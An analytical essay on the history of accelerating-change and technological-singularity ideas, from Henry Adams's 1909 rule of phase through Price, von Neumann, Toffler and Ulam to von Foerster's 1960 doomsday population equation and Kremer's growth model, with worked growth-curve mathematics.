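# Does the idea of a technological singularity add anything to earlier accounts of accelerating change?

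## What accelerating change and the singularity each claim

Accelerating change is the claim that technological or social change has been speeding up. A technological singularity is a supposed future turning point in technology that transforms human affairs, though authors differ on what causes it and what it consists of. Most of them start from acceleration, but people were extrapolating acceleration to a final date well before anyone wrote of a technological singularity. The American historian Henry Adams did so in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay he dated 1 January 1909. He calculated that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921, or in about 2025 if the phase of history he thought had ended in 1900 instead lasted until 2000.

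Adams had therefore already described acceleration, proposed a formula and given a date. The British mathematician I. J. Good, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about the subject decades later, and it is not obvious what was left for them to add.

Much depends on which claim one has in mind. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term and complained that writers often run them together. Four claims carry most of the argument:

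1. Progress speeds up. This is accelerating change itself.
2. Growth becomes infinite at a date. Some measurable quantity follows an equation that gives an infinite value at a finite time, called a finite-time singularity.
3. Machines improve themselves. Machines take over the design of machines, and each generation designs the next. Good's name for the runaway version is the intelligence explosion.
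4. Nobody can predict the future past a certain point. In Vinge's version, the event horizon claim, that point comes when minds greater than human exist.

Early accounts already mixed the two ideas. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence combines acceleration, a mathematical term that suggests infinity, and something close to unpredictability, but it does not mention self-improving machines. Vinge made those more central in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), also circulated as *Technological Singularity*. He opened by calling acceleration the central feature of the twentieth century,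 and two sentences later identified the "precise cause" of the coming change as the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Acceleration alone is not evidence that such entities are coming, though a reader can easily take it that way.

### The shapes of growth

Claims about acceleration and infinity both describe the shape of a curve, and in everyday speech people call nearly all of the shapes that matter "exponential". Suppose a quantity x, such as an index of what technology can do, starts at 1.

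Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same (about 69 years at 1% a year) and the quantity is finite at every date. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises and the doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of super-exponential growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. Logistic growth, or an S-curve, starts like an exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling.

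| Growth | Rule | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 99 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 0.01 a year | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| S-curve | about 1% a year at first, ceiling at 100 | 1.64 | 2.09 | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Exponential | 1% a year throughout | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| Super-exponential, always finite | 1% a year at first, 0.02 points more with each year | 2.12 | 3.72 | 7.17 | 7.39 |
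| Hyperbolic | 1% a year at first, rate rises in step with x | 2 | 4 | 100 | infinite |

One equation covers the linear, exponential and hyperbolic cases:

dx/dt = k x^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which x rises, k is a constant, and e (not the base of natural logarithms) sets how strongly x affects its own growth. Growth is linear when e = −1, because x then has no effect on its own growth, and exponential when e = 0. When e is above 0, the percentage growth rate, k x^e, rises with x, and x becomes infinite at a finite date.

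Finding the date takes one step of calculus, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The time x needs for a small gain dx is the gain divided by the speed. Adding up those times all the way from the starting value x0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dx / (k x^(1+e)) = 1 / (e k x0^e)

The total time is finite because each successive stretch of growth takes so much less time than the one before. For e = 0 the same sum has no limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.

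If x0 = 1, k = 0.01 a year and e = 1, the formula gives t* = 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5, so any finite number of doublings takes less than 100 years in total. The quantity reaches 100 at year 99 and becomes infinite at year 100. Exponential growth at 1% a year would reach only 2.7 by then.

The contrast is less sharp when e is small. With e = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, x diverges at year 1000 instead of year 100. At year 100 it is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential in the table and 2.67 for the S-curve, so a century of even slightly noisy data could hardly separate the three. By year 500 the values are roughly 1,024, 148 and 60, and only the first curve diverges at a finite date. Anyone who infers a finite-time singularity from past growth is therefore relying on the choice of equation at least as much as on the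 data.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date either. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite at every date. A quantity becomes infinite at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

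Whether change is accelerating also depends on what x measures. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard scores for playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is in essence a logarithm, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period. Whether chess programs are improving at an accelerating rate thus depends on the scale, and a claim of accelerating change is incomplete until its author names one. The claim that a quantity grows to infinity by a certain date holds on either scale, because its logarithm also grows without bound by that date.

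### How the claims come apart

Change can accelerate even if none of the other three claims is true. Exponential growth speeds up in absolute terms, since 1% of a larger number is a larger number, but it never becomes infinite. It can also be highly predictable. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Walsh cites it as an exponential trend that gave reasonably accurate forecasts for decades, and engineers used it in their planning.

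A growth model can reach infinity at a finite date without including intelligent machines. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, larger populations produce more inventions, and more inventions support larger populations. Population then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which is the case e = 1, and the equations break down at a finite date.

It is harder to get infinity without acceleration, because a quantity that becomes infinite must speed up on the way there. But the acceleration may be only in the measure used. Ord considers the average time a machine runs between failures. If a machine starts out failing at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls steadily by one percentage point a year, it fails on average once every 10 tasks at the start, once every 20 after five years and once every 100 after nine. After ten years it no longer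 fails, so the average time between failures is infinite, although the machine has only become reliable at one set of tasks.

Self-improvement may level off. Walsh supposes a system whose every gain is half the size of the one before. If it starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, it can redesign itself for ever without getting past 2. Ord adds a limit that holds even when the gains are enormous. If each generation needs some minimum time to build its successor, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total. Ord's point seems more damaging to anyone who infers a finite-time singularity directly from self-improving machines, since real design work takes time.

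The event horizon claim can also be true without the others. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, so machines eventually overtake humans. If greater minds make the future unpredictable, that happens here after decades of steady progress, with no infinity and with human engineers doing all the design. The overtaking might still surprise people, because they notice differences near the human level far more than differences well below it.

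The claim that progress will become infinite is the closest to the mathematical meaning of "singularity", and it has the fewest believers. Sandberg found few, if any, authors who thought infinite progress plausible. Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He defends hyperbolic equations because a hyperbola, like an exponential, can fit the early part of an S-curve very well, and may do so across a wide range of capabilities before some limit takes over. For a long time, the people who fitted such curves had little to do with the people who wrote about superhuman machines. The blog essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* recounts that Heinz von Foerster's 1960 population model reached infinity in 2026, give or take a few years. In 2011, another blog essay, *singularity as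 phase transition*, observed that work of this kind had had almost no influence on people who think about a technological singularity.

### A yardstick for added content

The following sections use this report's own rule for deciding whether a later account adds anything to earlier ones. A later account adds content if it rules out something that earlier accounts allowed, includes a cause they lacked, or yields a measurement that could refute it. A new name or a wider audience does not count.

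Suppose one author writes that progress is speeding up, and a second writes that it is speeding up along a hyperbola that ends in a stated year. The second account adds content because it rules out exponentials and S-curves and gives readers a date to check. By this rule, a third author who calls the same curve a singularity and sells a million books adds nothing, although the books may well change what people work on. The rule may be too strict for a historian of ideas.

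A claim can also have content without being true. A forecast that gives a date, for example, has enough content to be proved wrong if the date passes without the predicted event.

### The main authors by date

- 1909: Henry Adams puts the limit of thought at 1921, or at about 2025.
- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam reports his conversation with John von Neumann about an "essential singularity".
- 1960: Heinz von Foerster fits world population to a curve that becomes infinite in 2026.
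- 1965: I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- 1970: Alvin Toffler publishes *Future Shock*, on people's difficulty in adapting to accelerating change.
- 1985: Ray Solomonoff models computers that speed up the research behind their own successors.
- 1993: Michael Kremer derives hyperbolic growth from the feedback between population and technology.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
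- 1999–2005: Ray Kurzweil sets out his law of accelerating returns and dates the singularity to about 2045.
- 2026: Toby Ord separates growth that outruns every exponential from growth that becomes infinite.

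## Accounts of acceleration from Henry Adams to Alvin Toffler

Henry Adams tried to quantify the speed of history in 1904 and again in 1909. The 1909 attempt produced the dates 1921 and 2025. The 1904 attempt has more evidence behind it and shows more clearly what he thought was speeding up.

### Adams's law of acceleration

In "A Law of Acceleration," a chapter of his memoir *The Education of Henry Adams* (1918), Adams used coal to measure the movement of society as a whole, because people in the nineteenth century had measured their own progress by it. He estimated that world coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

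Adams's ten-year doubling measures the power obtained from coal rather than the tons of coal used. He estimated that engines in 1900 got three to four times more power out of each ton than engines had in 1840. Six doublings would have multiplied power by 64, so on his estimate tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Growth is exponential by either measure, and neither implies a final date.

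Adams used ocean steamers as a cross-check. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for every ten years took him back to 234 horsepower in 1835, which he thought accurate enough. But the figure of 234 comes from the ten-year rule itself. It would support the rule only if Adams had compared it with the engines of a real ship of 1835, and he does not mention one.

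Adams had no statistics for earlier centuries. He proposed a doubling time of 50 or perhaps 25 years for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the period mattered little once one admitted the acceleration. The period does matter, however, for deciding what kind of growth this is. A fall in the doubling time from 25 or 50 years to ten would make the growth super-exponential, but Adams only guessed at the earlier figure.

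He then offered a tidier formula, in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the century before. If one century has a force of 2, the next four have 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This sequence eventually grows faster than any exponential, but its value is finite in every century. Adams wrote that "any other formula would do as well". He chose squares because they were simple, and did not claim to have derived the formula.

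Adams forecast that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine. Ten more doublings between 1900 and 2000 would have multiplied the power in use by 1,024. World energy use rose roughly ten to twenty times, doubling every 23 to 30 years. Useful power rose more because engines became more efficient, but the increase was still far below a thousandfold. Growth in power, the measure Adams trusted most, therefore slowed in the century after he chose it.

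Adams also proposed a cause for the acceleration, a feedback loop in which the forces of nature attract human minds, the minds capture some of those forces, and each capture strengthens the attraction. As evidence, he cited growth in the number of people engaged in what he called pursuing force, which he thought had risen from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. Although the investigators can in principle be counted, the only way to measure the attraction is by the growth that Adams used it to explain.

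Adams left open how the process would end. The mind might swing round into a new equilibrium like a comet, or burn up like a meteor. If it behaved like a plant, it would reach its limits of growth, following an S-curve. In any case, Adams thought, another generation of acceleration would require a new kind of social mind, and the existing one "would need to jump" to become it.

### The rule of phase

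By 1909 Adams had replaced the coal figures with a theory, which he set out in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. His brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took the title from the American physicist Willard Gibbs, who had worked out the conditions under which phases of matter, such as ice, water and vapour, exist together. Adams treated human thought as a substance of the same sort, which changes from one phase to the next at critical points. He replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration.

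The French thinkers Turgot and Auguste Comte had divided the history of thought into stages, and Adams cited both. His own phases were the religious, the mechanical, the electric and the ethereal, the last named after the ether, which physicists of his day believed filled space. He thought only the break between religious and mechanical thought was beyond dispute. It fell somewhere between 1500 and 1700, and he set it at 1600. He ended the mechanical phase in 1900, around the time of the discovery of radium, which he thought dismayed physicists as much as Galileo had dismayed the Church.

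To calculate anything more he needed a law of motion. He first tried gravity, with the comet of 1843 as his model, and gave it up because a comet gains speed far too slowly. Human power, by his reckoning, had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. So he turned to what he called the electric law of squares, by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion of the phase before it. Then he applied the same rule to time in reverse, so that each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

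1. The mechanical phase runs from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years.
2. The religious phase before it lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years.
3. The electric phase after it lasts √300 years, which Adams rounds to 17.5, and ends in 1917.
4. The ethereal phase lasts √17.5 years, or about 4, and brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

Adams came closest to checking his calculations against evidence with the figure of 90,000 years. He believed few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years since the leap from instinct to thought, so his figure was at least about the right size.

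Adams also considered a mechanical phase that lasted another hundred years, for a total of 400. An electric phase of 20 years and an ethereal phase of about 4.5 would follow, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025. Adams called the effect on the last term of the series negligible. The last phase is indeed only a few months longer, but it ends more than a century later.

Adams allowed two endings. In one, the current of thought stops flowing and an indefinitely long stationary period follows, such as the British philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen. Five years earlier, Adams had described Mill's stationary period as a comforting faith in which an older generation had died happy. In the other ending, people go on capturing the forces of the molecule, the atom and the electron until they control "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with consequences as surprising as the change of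 water to vapour. He said he could no more describe those consequences than an ape could have described man, a comparison that anticipates Vinge's limit on prediction.

### Does the rule of phase work?

Adams's results depend on his having counted in years. The square root of a length of time is not itself a length of time. Three hundred years are also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so an Adams who counted in months would have given the electric phase 60 months, or 5 years, instead of 17. Every other result changes too:

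| Unit of time | Religious phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |

If the calculation is done in months, thought reached its limit before Adams wrote the essay, and if it is done in centuries, thought has almost 180 years left. Nothing about the history of thought favours one unit over another, and changing the unit also removes the agreement with the anthropologists. The formula of squares from 1904 has the same defect. A force of 2 becomes 4, but in units a tenth the size the same force is 20 and becomes 400, which is 40 of the original units.

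Adams's series also has no end. If one keeps taking square roots in years, the phases after the ethereal one last 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. The lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so their total grows without limit, whereas the doubling times of a hyperbolic curve have a finite sum. Adams got his date by stopping after the fourth phase because he believed that in the ethereal phase thought would have only itself left to think about, a philosophical judgement that no arithmetic supports.

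Dividing each phase by a constant would have avoided both problems. The religious phase in Adams's scheme is 300 times as long as the mechanical one. If each later phase were again 300 times shorter than the one before, the electric phase would last a year, all later phases together would last little more than a day, and the series would reach a true end in 1901, whatever unit of time was used.

In practice, Adams's forecast is the year the mechanical phase ended plus about twenty years, because the last two phases together last 20 to 25 years for any plausible length of the mechanical phase. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on when one thinks people stopped thinking in mechanical terms. Adams suggested that a physicist might choose 1870, around the time the dynamo came into use, but he did not calculate the result. A mechanical phase of 270 years, ending in 1870, puts the limit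 in 1890.

It is unclear how seriously Adams meant any of this. He introduced the calculation as a guess made "merely for the amusement of guessing". His brother Brooks admitted that Henry loved a paradox but insisted that he never trifled with serious subjects. William Jordy, in the fullest study of Adams's science (1952), accused him of distortion and ignorance. Burich, in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987), answered that Adams had read widely in the physics of his day and deliberately used its paradoxes to unsettle historians who believed in steady progress. Burich is mostly defending a later work, the *Letter to American Teachers of History* (1910), and Adams's knowledge of physics does not justify the square roots in the earlier calculation. But Burich does show that by 1910 Adams had come to treat acceleration as a symptom of decline. In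 the *Letter*, society uses up energy that it can never recover, and the harder people try to escape the loss, the faster it comes.

### What Fuller and Price counted

Adams's coal figures included a gain in efficiency, with each ton yielding three or four times as much power. The American designer Buckminster Fuller focused on such gains. In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938) he coined the word "ephemeralization" for doing more and more with less and less material, time and energy. He measured performance per unit of input and attributed the gains to industrial design that draws on new science. Better alloys, for example, carry the same load with less metal, and radio carries messages without wire. He later liked to cite a quarter-ton communications satellite that, by his account, outperformed 175,000 tons of transatlantic copper cable.

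The ratio in that example is 700,000 to one, but it compares only two technologies. Ephemeralization describes the direction of change but not its rate, so it is compatible with exponential growth in performance, slower growth, or a few large jumps separated by long pauses. Some of the possible gains are also limited. An engine that turns 10% of its fuel's energy into work can improve at most tenfold, because no engine delivers more energy than it takes in. Weight has no such easily stated limit, which may be why Fuller's best examples come from communications.

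Fuller made one chart with dates, a 1946 plot of the years in which chemists had isolated the elements. He read the crowding of discoveries in recent centuries as the profile of an accelerating industrial revolution. But only about ninety elements occur in nature, so any curve of their discovery has to flatten. The British-born historian of science Derek de Solla Price plotted the same kind of count in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and saw an S-curve. Chemists had found elements faster and faster until their methods stopped yielding new ones. Then physical methods started a new rise, and the manufacture of elements heavier than uranium started another.

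Price mainly studied the size of science itself. He counted journals, papers and scientists, and found that most of the counts had grown exponentially since the seventeenth century, doubling every 10 to 15 years. A quantity that doubles every 15 years grows tenfold every half-century. He explained that science, like a colony of rabbits or anything else that grows exponentially, grows in proportion to its existing size, because scientists train more scientists and each paper prompts others.

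The doubling time depended on how strictly he counted. A loose count of everything that passed for science doubled in about 10 years, a stricter one in about 15, and a count of only the most important work in about 20. Over 60 years, the counts grow by factors of 64, 16 and 8. All three are exponential, but the number of loosely counted papers per important discovery rises eightfold. Someone who counts papers will therefore find far more acceleration than someone who counts important discoveries, much as Adams found more by measuring power than he would have by measuring tons of coal.

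One of Price's calculations explains why people living through exponential growth so readily believe that their own time is special. Suppose the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each works for 45. Over one working life, the number who have ever lived doubles three times, an eightfold increase, so seven out of every eight scientists in history are alive at the end of it. Price put the actual share in his own day at 80 to 90%. The share would have been the same in 1800 and stays the same for as long as the doubling time does, so it doesn't show that any one period is unique.

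Price thought science could not keep growing at the same rate for long. Population grows much more slowly than science, and if both trends continued there would eventually be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He concluded that growth on the old pattern must end in less than a century and might already have begun to slow. Science might then level off, swing violently around a ceiling, or start a new S-curve on top of the old one if its nature changed enough. That last possibility weakens the forecast, since a later rise would count as a new curve and not as evidence against him. Still, Price had the most data of any of these writers, and he concluded from them that acceleration was ending.

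His ceiling, which he based on the supply of scientists and money, applies to research done by people. He did not consider what would happen if something else did the research.

### Von Neumann, Toffler and the human pace

The mathematician John von Neumann, whose conversation Ulam recalled, had already published his own account of accelerating technology in 1955. *Can We Survive Technology?*, written while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described a crisis caused by the size of the earth.

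Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied more energy, better control over machinery and people, and faster communication. Von Neumann argued that these advances mostly did not shorten operations, because human reaction times, habits and physiology fix most time scales. People instead used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time, and states, firms and markets grew to match. As long as there was room to expand, expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created.

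John von Neumann argued that by the middle of the twentieth century technology's effects already spanned the globe, so further acceleration could no longer be absorbed by spreading them over a larger area. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe had become too small to survive a military reverse, and he expected that new weapons would soon make existing nations as insecure as a state the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. He expected the resulting crisis to grow beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and declined to guess when or how it would end.

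Von Neumann thought technology would keep accelerating and that the limit lay in the space in which it operates. He thought energy might become free within a few decades, like "the unmetered air", which is close to the atomic servitude Adams had imagined in 1909. He also expected deliberate control of the climate within decades, and thought it would bind nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war. Neither free energy nor climate control had arrived by 1980, and neither has since. He had better grounds for his passing remark that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

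Computers play a small part in the essay. Von Neumann described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed millions of operations a second, and he expected them to take over much industrial control and economic planning. In another article of the period, *Defense in Atomic War*, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which makes a thousandfold increase in ten years. That is ten times the rate Adams found for coal. Von Neumann had evidence of faster growth than any earlier writer on acceleration, but he did not base his argument for a crisis on it.

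He was still cautious about prediction. He wrote that even small changes in technology transform politics and society in ways that people cannot foresee, and that most first guesses about them turn out wrong. This claim about unpredictability does not depend on superhuman minds or imply that human affairs will end. He thought that the human species had an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble".

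The American journalist Alvin Toffler also started from a fixed human pace, and he located the crisis in the individual. In *Future Shock* (1970), he used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when they face too much change in too short a time. He believed that the human capacity to adapt had a limit, even if technology might not, and that millions of people were approaching that limit.

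Toffler illustrated the acceleration by dividing the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. People spent about 650 of these in caves. Writing has existed only for the last 70, printing has reached large numbers of people only in the last six, and the electric motor has existed only for the last two. Most goods in daily use date from the 800th. He also traced the top speed of travel, from a camel caravan at eight miles an hour to spacecraft at about 18,000. This increase soon stopped. People in orbit still travel at about 18,000 miles an hour, because gravity sets that speed, and airliners are no faster than they were when *Future Shock* came out.

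Toffler's most careful-looking evidence concerned household appliances. Those introduced in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while a group introduced between 1939 and 1959 took only eight. Part of the difference must be an artefact of the study's timing. Appliances launched in the 1950s had not been on sale for 34 years even by 1970, and the study was done before then. Production of the slower ones was still rising, so they could not raise the later group's average.

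Toffler argued that change accelerates because technology feeds on itself. An invention makes others possible, its spread helps to produce more ideas, and new knowledge drives the cycle. He said the computer contributed to this by greatly increasing the speed at which people acquire knowledge. The idea of tools that speed up the making of new tools was therefore already in a bestseller in 1970.

To show that change does harm, Toffler relied on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had given points to events such as a marriage, a bereavement or a new job and found that people with high totals were more likely to fall ill. This gives Toffler's theory a test that Adams's never had. But marriage and bereavement are not products of technological acceleration. The research supports the claim that a great deal of change can make a person ill, but it does not show that people in 1970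 had more such change than their grandparents, who lived through more early deaths and many of whom emigrated. Toffler argued that point mainly by example.

### Ulam's sentence in its place

Ulam's remark about an "essential singularity" appears on page 5 of his obituary of von Neumann, in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character. Immediately before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, quoting him as saying that the "interests of humanity may change" and that entirely different things may occupy the human mind. The next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

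Ulam puts the remark about changing interests in quotation marks, but not the sentence about the singularity, which describes in his own words what "one conversation centered on". He does not say which of the two men brought up the singularity, or when they talked. He also does not mention machines there, although later in the obituary he describes von Neumann's work on electronic computers and his unfinished theory of automata. The remark about changing interests, which comes just before, suggests one way human affairs could cease to go on "as we know them": people could stop caring about the things they care about now. The 1955 essay suggests another, that the world could run out of room. Neither reading is certain, but both are better supported than the idea that the two men were discussing superhuman computers.

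"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A singularity is a point at which such a function stops behaving smoothly. At one kind, called a pole, the size of the function grows towards infinity from whatever direction one approaches. The function 1/z has a pole at z = 0, and a population curve like von Foerster's, which rises to infinity at a date, behaves in much the same way. An essential singularity is wilder. The standard example is

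f(z) = e^(1/z)

at z = 0, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If z approaches zero through the positive numbers, the function explodes: at z = 0.01 it is e^100, or about 3 followed by 43 zeros. If z approaches through the negative numbers, the function vanishes, and at z = −0.01 it is e^(−100), which is practically nothing. Along the imaginary axis it keeps the size 1 and circles round faster and faster without settling. A theorem of the French mathematician Émile Picard goes further. However small a region one draws around an essential singularity, the function takes every complex value in it infinitely often, with at most one exception.

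In its technical sense, then, the phrase would suit a future that could turn out in almost any way more than it would suit a future of infinite progress. But nothing shows that Ulam or von Neumann meant it technically, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word. Ulam did like mathematical figures of speech. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics is a way of extending a function beyond the region where one first knows it. A singularity can block such an extension, so the two images fit together, but Ulam does not connect them and the fit may be an accident.

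Later writers have turned Ulam's summary into a quotation from von Neumann. Vinge wrote in 1993 that Ulam "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" the sentence, which already attributes more to von Neumann than Ulam did. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, presented a shortened version as von Neumann's own words and left out the words about changes in the mode of human life, so that the sentence is about technology alone.

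A second supposed quotation from von Neumann, which is less well sourced, defines the singularity as the moment beyond which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov called it von Neumann's "alleged definition" and gave no source. A later page on the same website, Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, presents it as von Neumann's own working definition, and IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* credits him with the idea in slightly different words. The phrase appears neither in Ulam's account of the conversation nor in *Can We Survive Technology?*. The closest early wording is in the notes for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he asks about the notion that progress "may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid" and refers the reader to Ulam. Somebody may have mistaken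 Vinge's gloss for von Neumann's words, but the origin of the phrase remains unknown.

### What was new by 1970

By the rule set out in the first section, Adams added something in 1909 despite his arithmetic, because he named a date that could turn out to be wrong. Price added the most, because he used counts that others could repeat to rule out endless exponential growth in a science staffed by people. Von Neumann added a cause of crisis that earlier accounts lacked, and Toffler added a limit on adaptation that researchers could try to measure. Fuller added less, because he gave no rate for ephemeralization. By this rule, Ulam's sentence adds only a name, because it has no cause, date or measurement of its own.

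Writers had published accounts of acceleration, a final date, technology that feeds on itself and a break in human affairs before Vinge wrote about any of them, so later authors added less than their readers often suppose. But none of the writers in this section made the process depend on machines that design better machines.

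## Growth curves that become infinite at a date

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, announced in *Science* in November 1960 that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were at least half joking, but the date came from an equation they had fitted to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve could be compared with census figures, unlike Henry Adams's phases of thought.

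### The doomsday equation

A population can grow exponentially even if people don't affect one another. The economist Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that if two groups each grow by 1% a year, so do the two together. Biologists usually assume that as an animal population grows, more animals compete for the same food, so the growth rate falls and the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can communicate and so join forces against nature. They expected larger coalitions to do better at this, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They pointed to cities and mass communication as signs of this effect, but did not measure it separately.

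They wrote the idea as

dN/dt = a N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is world population and a and k are constants. This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section with e = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, left the 1958 figure out of the calculation, and found the constants that fitted the rest best:

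- t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

Because k is almost 1, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite. Population doubles when the years left halve, so the doubling time is always about half the time remaining. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. Extended backwards, it gives some 200,000 people a million years ago, which is reasonable, but it also places the first human, alone, 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

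The engineers claimed that Napoleon could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. Their own estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years, which is too wide to support naming a particular Friday. Their serious purpose was to argue for birth control. They wanted governments to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children.

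### What happened to the forecast

On 7 October 2026, five weeks before the date, the equation gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. But the forecast was fairly accurate for longer than this gap suggests. In the table, the actual figures up to 1990 come from the series Kremer compiled for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Date | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
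|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994. The failure was visible much sooner in the growth rate. On Kremer's figures, the rate peaked at an average of 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the equation implied only 1.6%. It then fell to 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, while the equation implied 1.9% and then 2.4%. It is now below 0.9%.

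The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday came at the late end of that margin, in 2032, and the other constants stayed the same, the population would still have to reach about 31 billion by the middle of 2026.

The fit failed because people began to have fewer children. Roodman gives the worldwide average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The equation could not account for this decline, because its growth rate depends only on the number of people. The later figure is close to the family size the engineers had recommended, although most parents reached it without the control mechanism the engineers had in mind.

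### Kremer's loop between people and technology

The engineers had assumed that more people meant faster growth, but Michael Kremer derived this relationship from two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until it uses up whatever extra food people have learned to produce. The economist Simon Kuznets added in 1960 that a larger population includes more potential inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so having more users does not reduce the benefit of having more inventors.

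Kremer's simplest model takes four steps:

1. Output is Y = A p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before.
2. Population settles at the level where output per person is just enough to keep it steady. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
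3. Each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at the percentage rate g p, where g measures inventiveness per person.
4. Population therefore grows at the percentage rate g p/(1−α), which is proportional to population itself.

The last step gives von Foerster's equation with e = 1, but this result depends on the exact form of the earlier steps. Roodman notes that the economist Ronald Lee linked population and technology in a slightly different equation in 1988. Its solutions grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. A feedback loop between people and technology explains why growth should speed up, but does not by itself produce a finite-time singularity.

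Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed very close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Kremer did not extrapolate the line, but extending it from 5.33 billion people in 1990 gives an infinite population about 36 years later, in 2026. This hardly confirms the engineers' date independently, since both calculations describe the same history, but it shows how closely the two curves agree.

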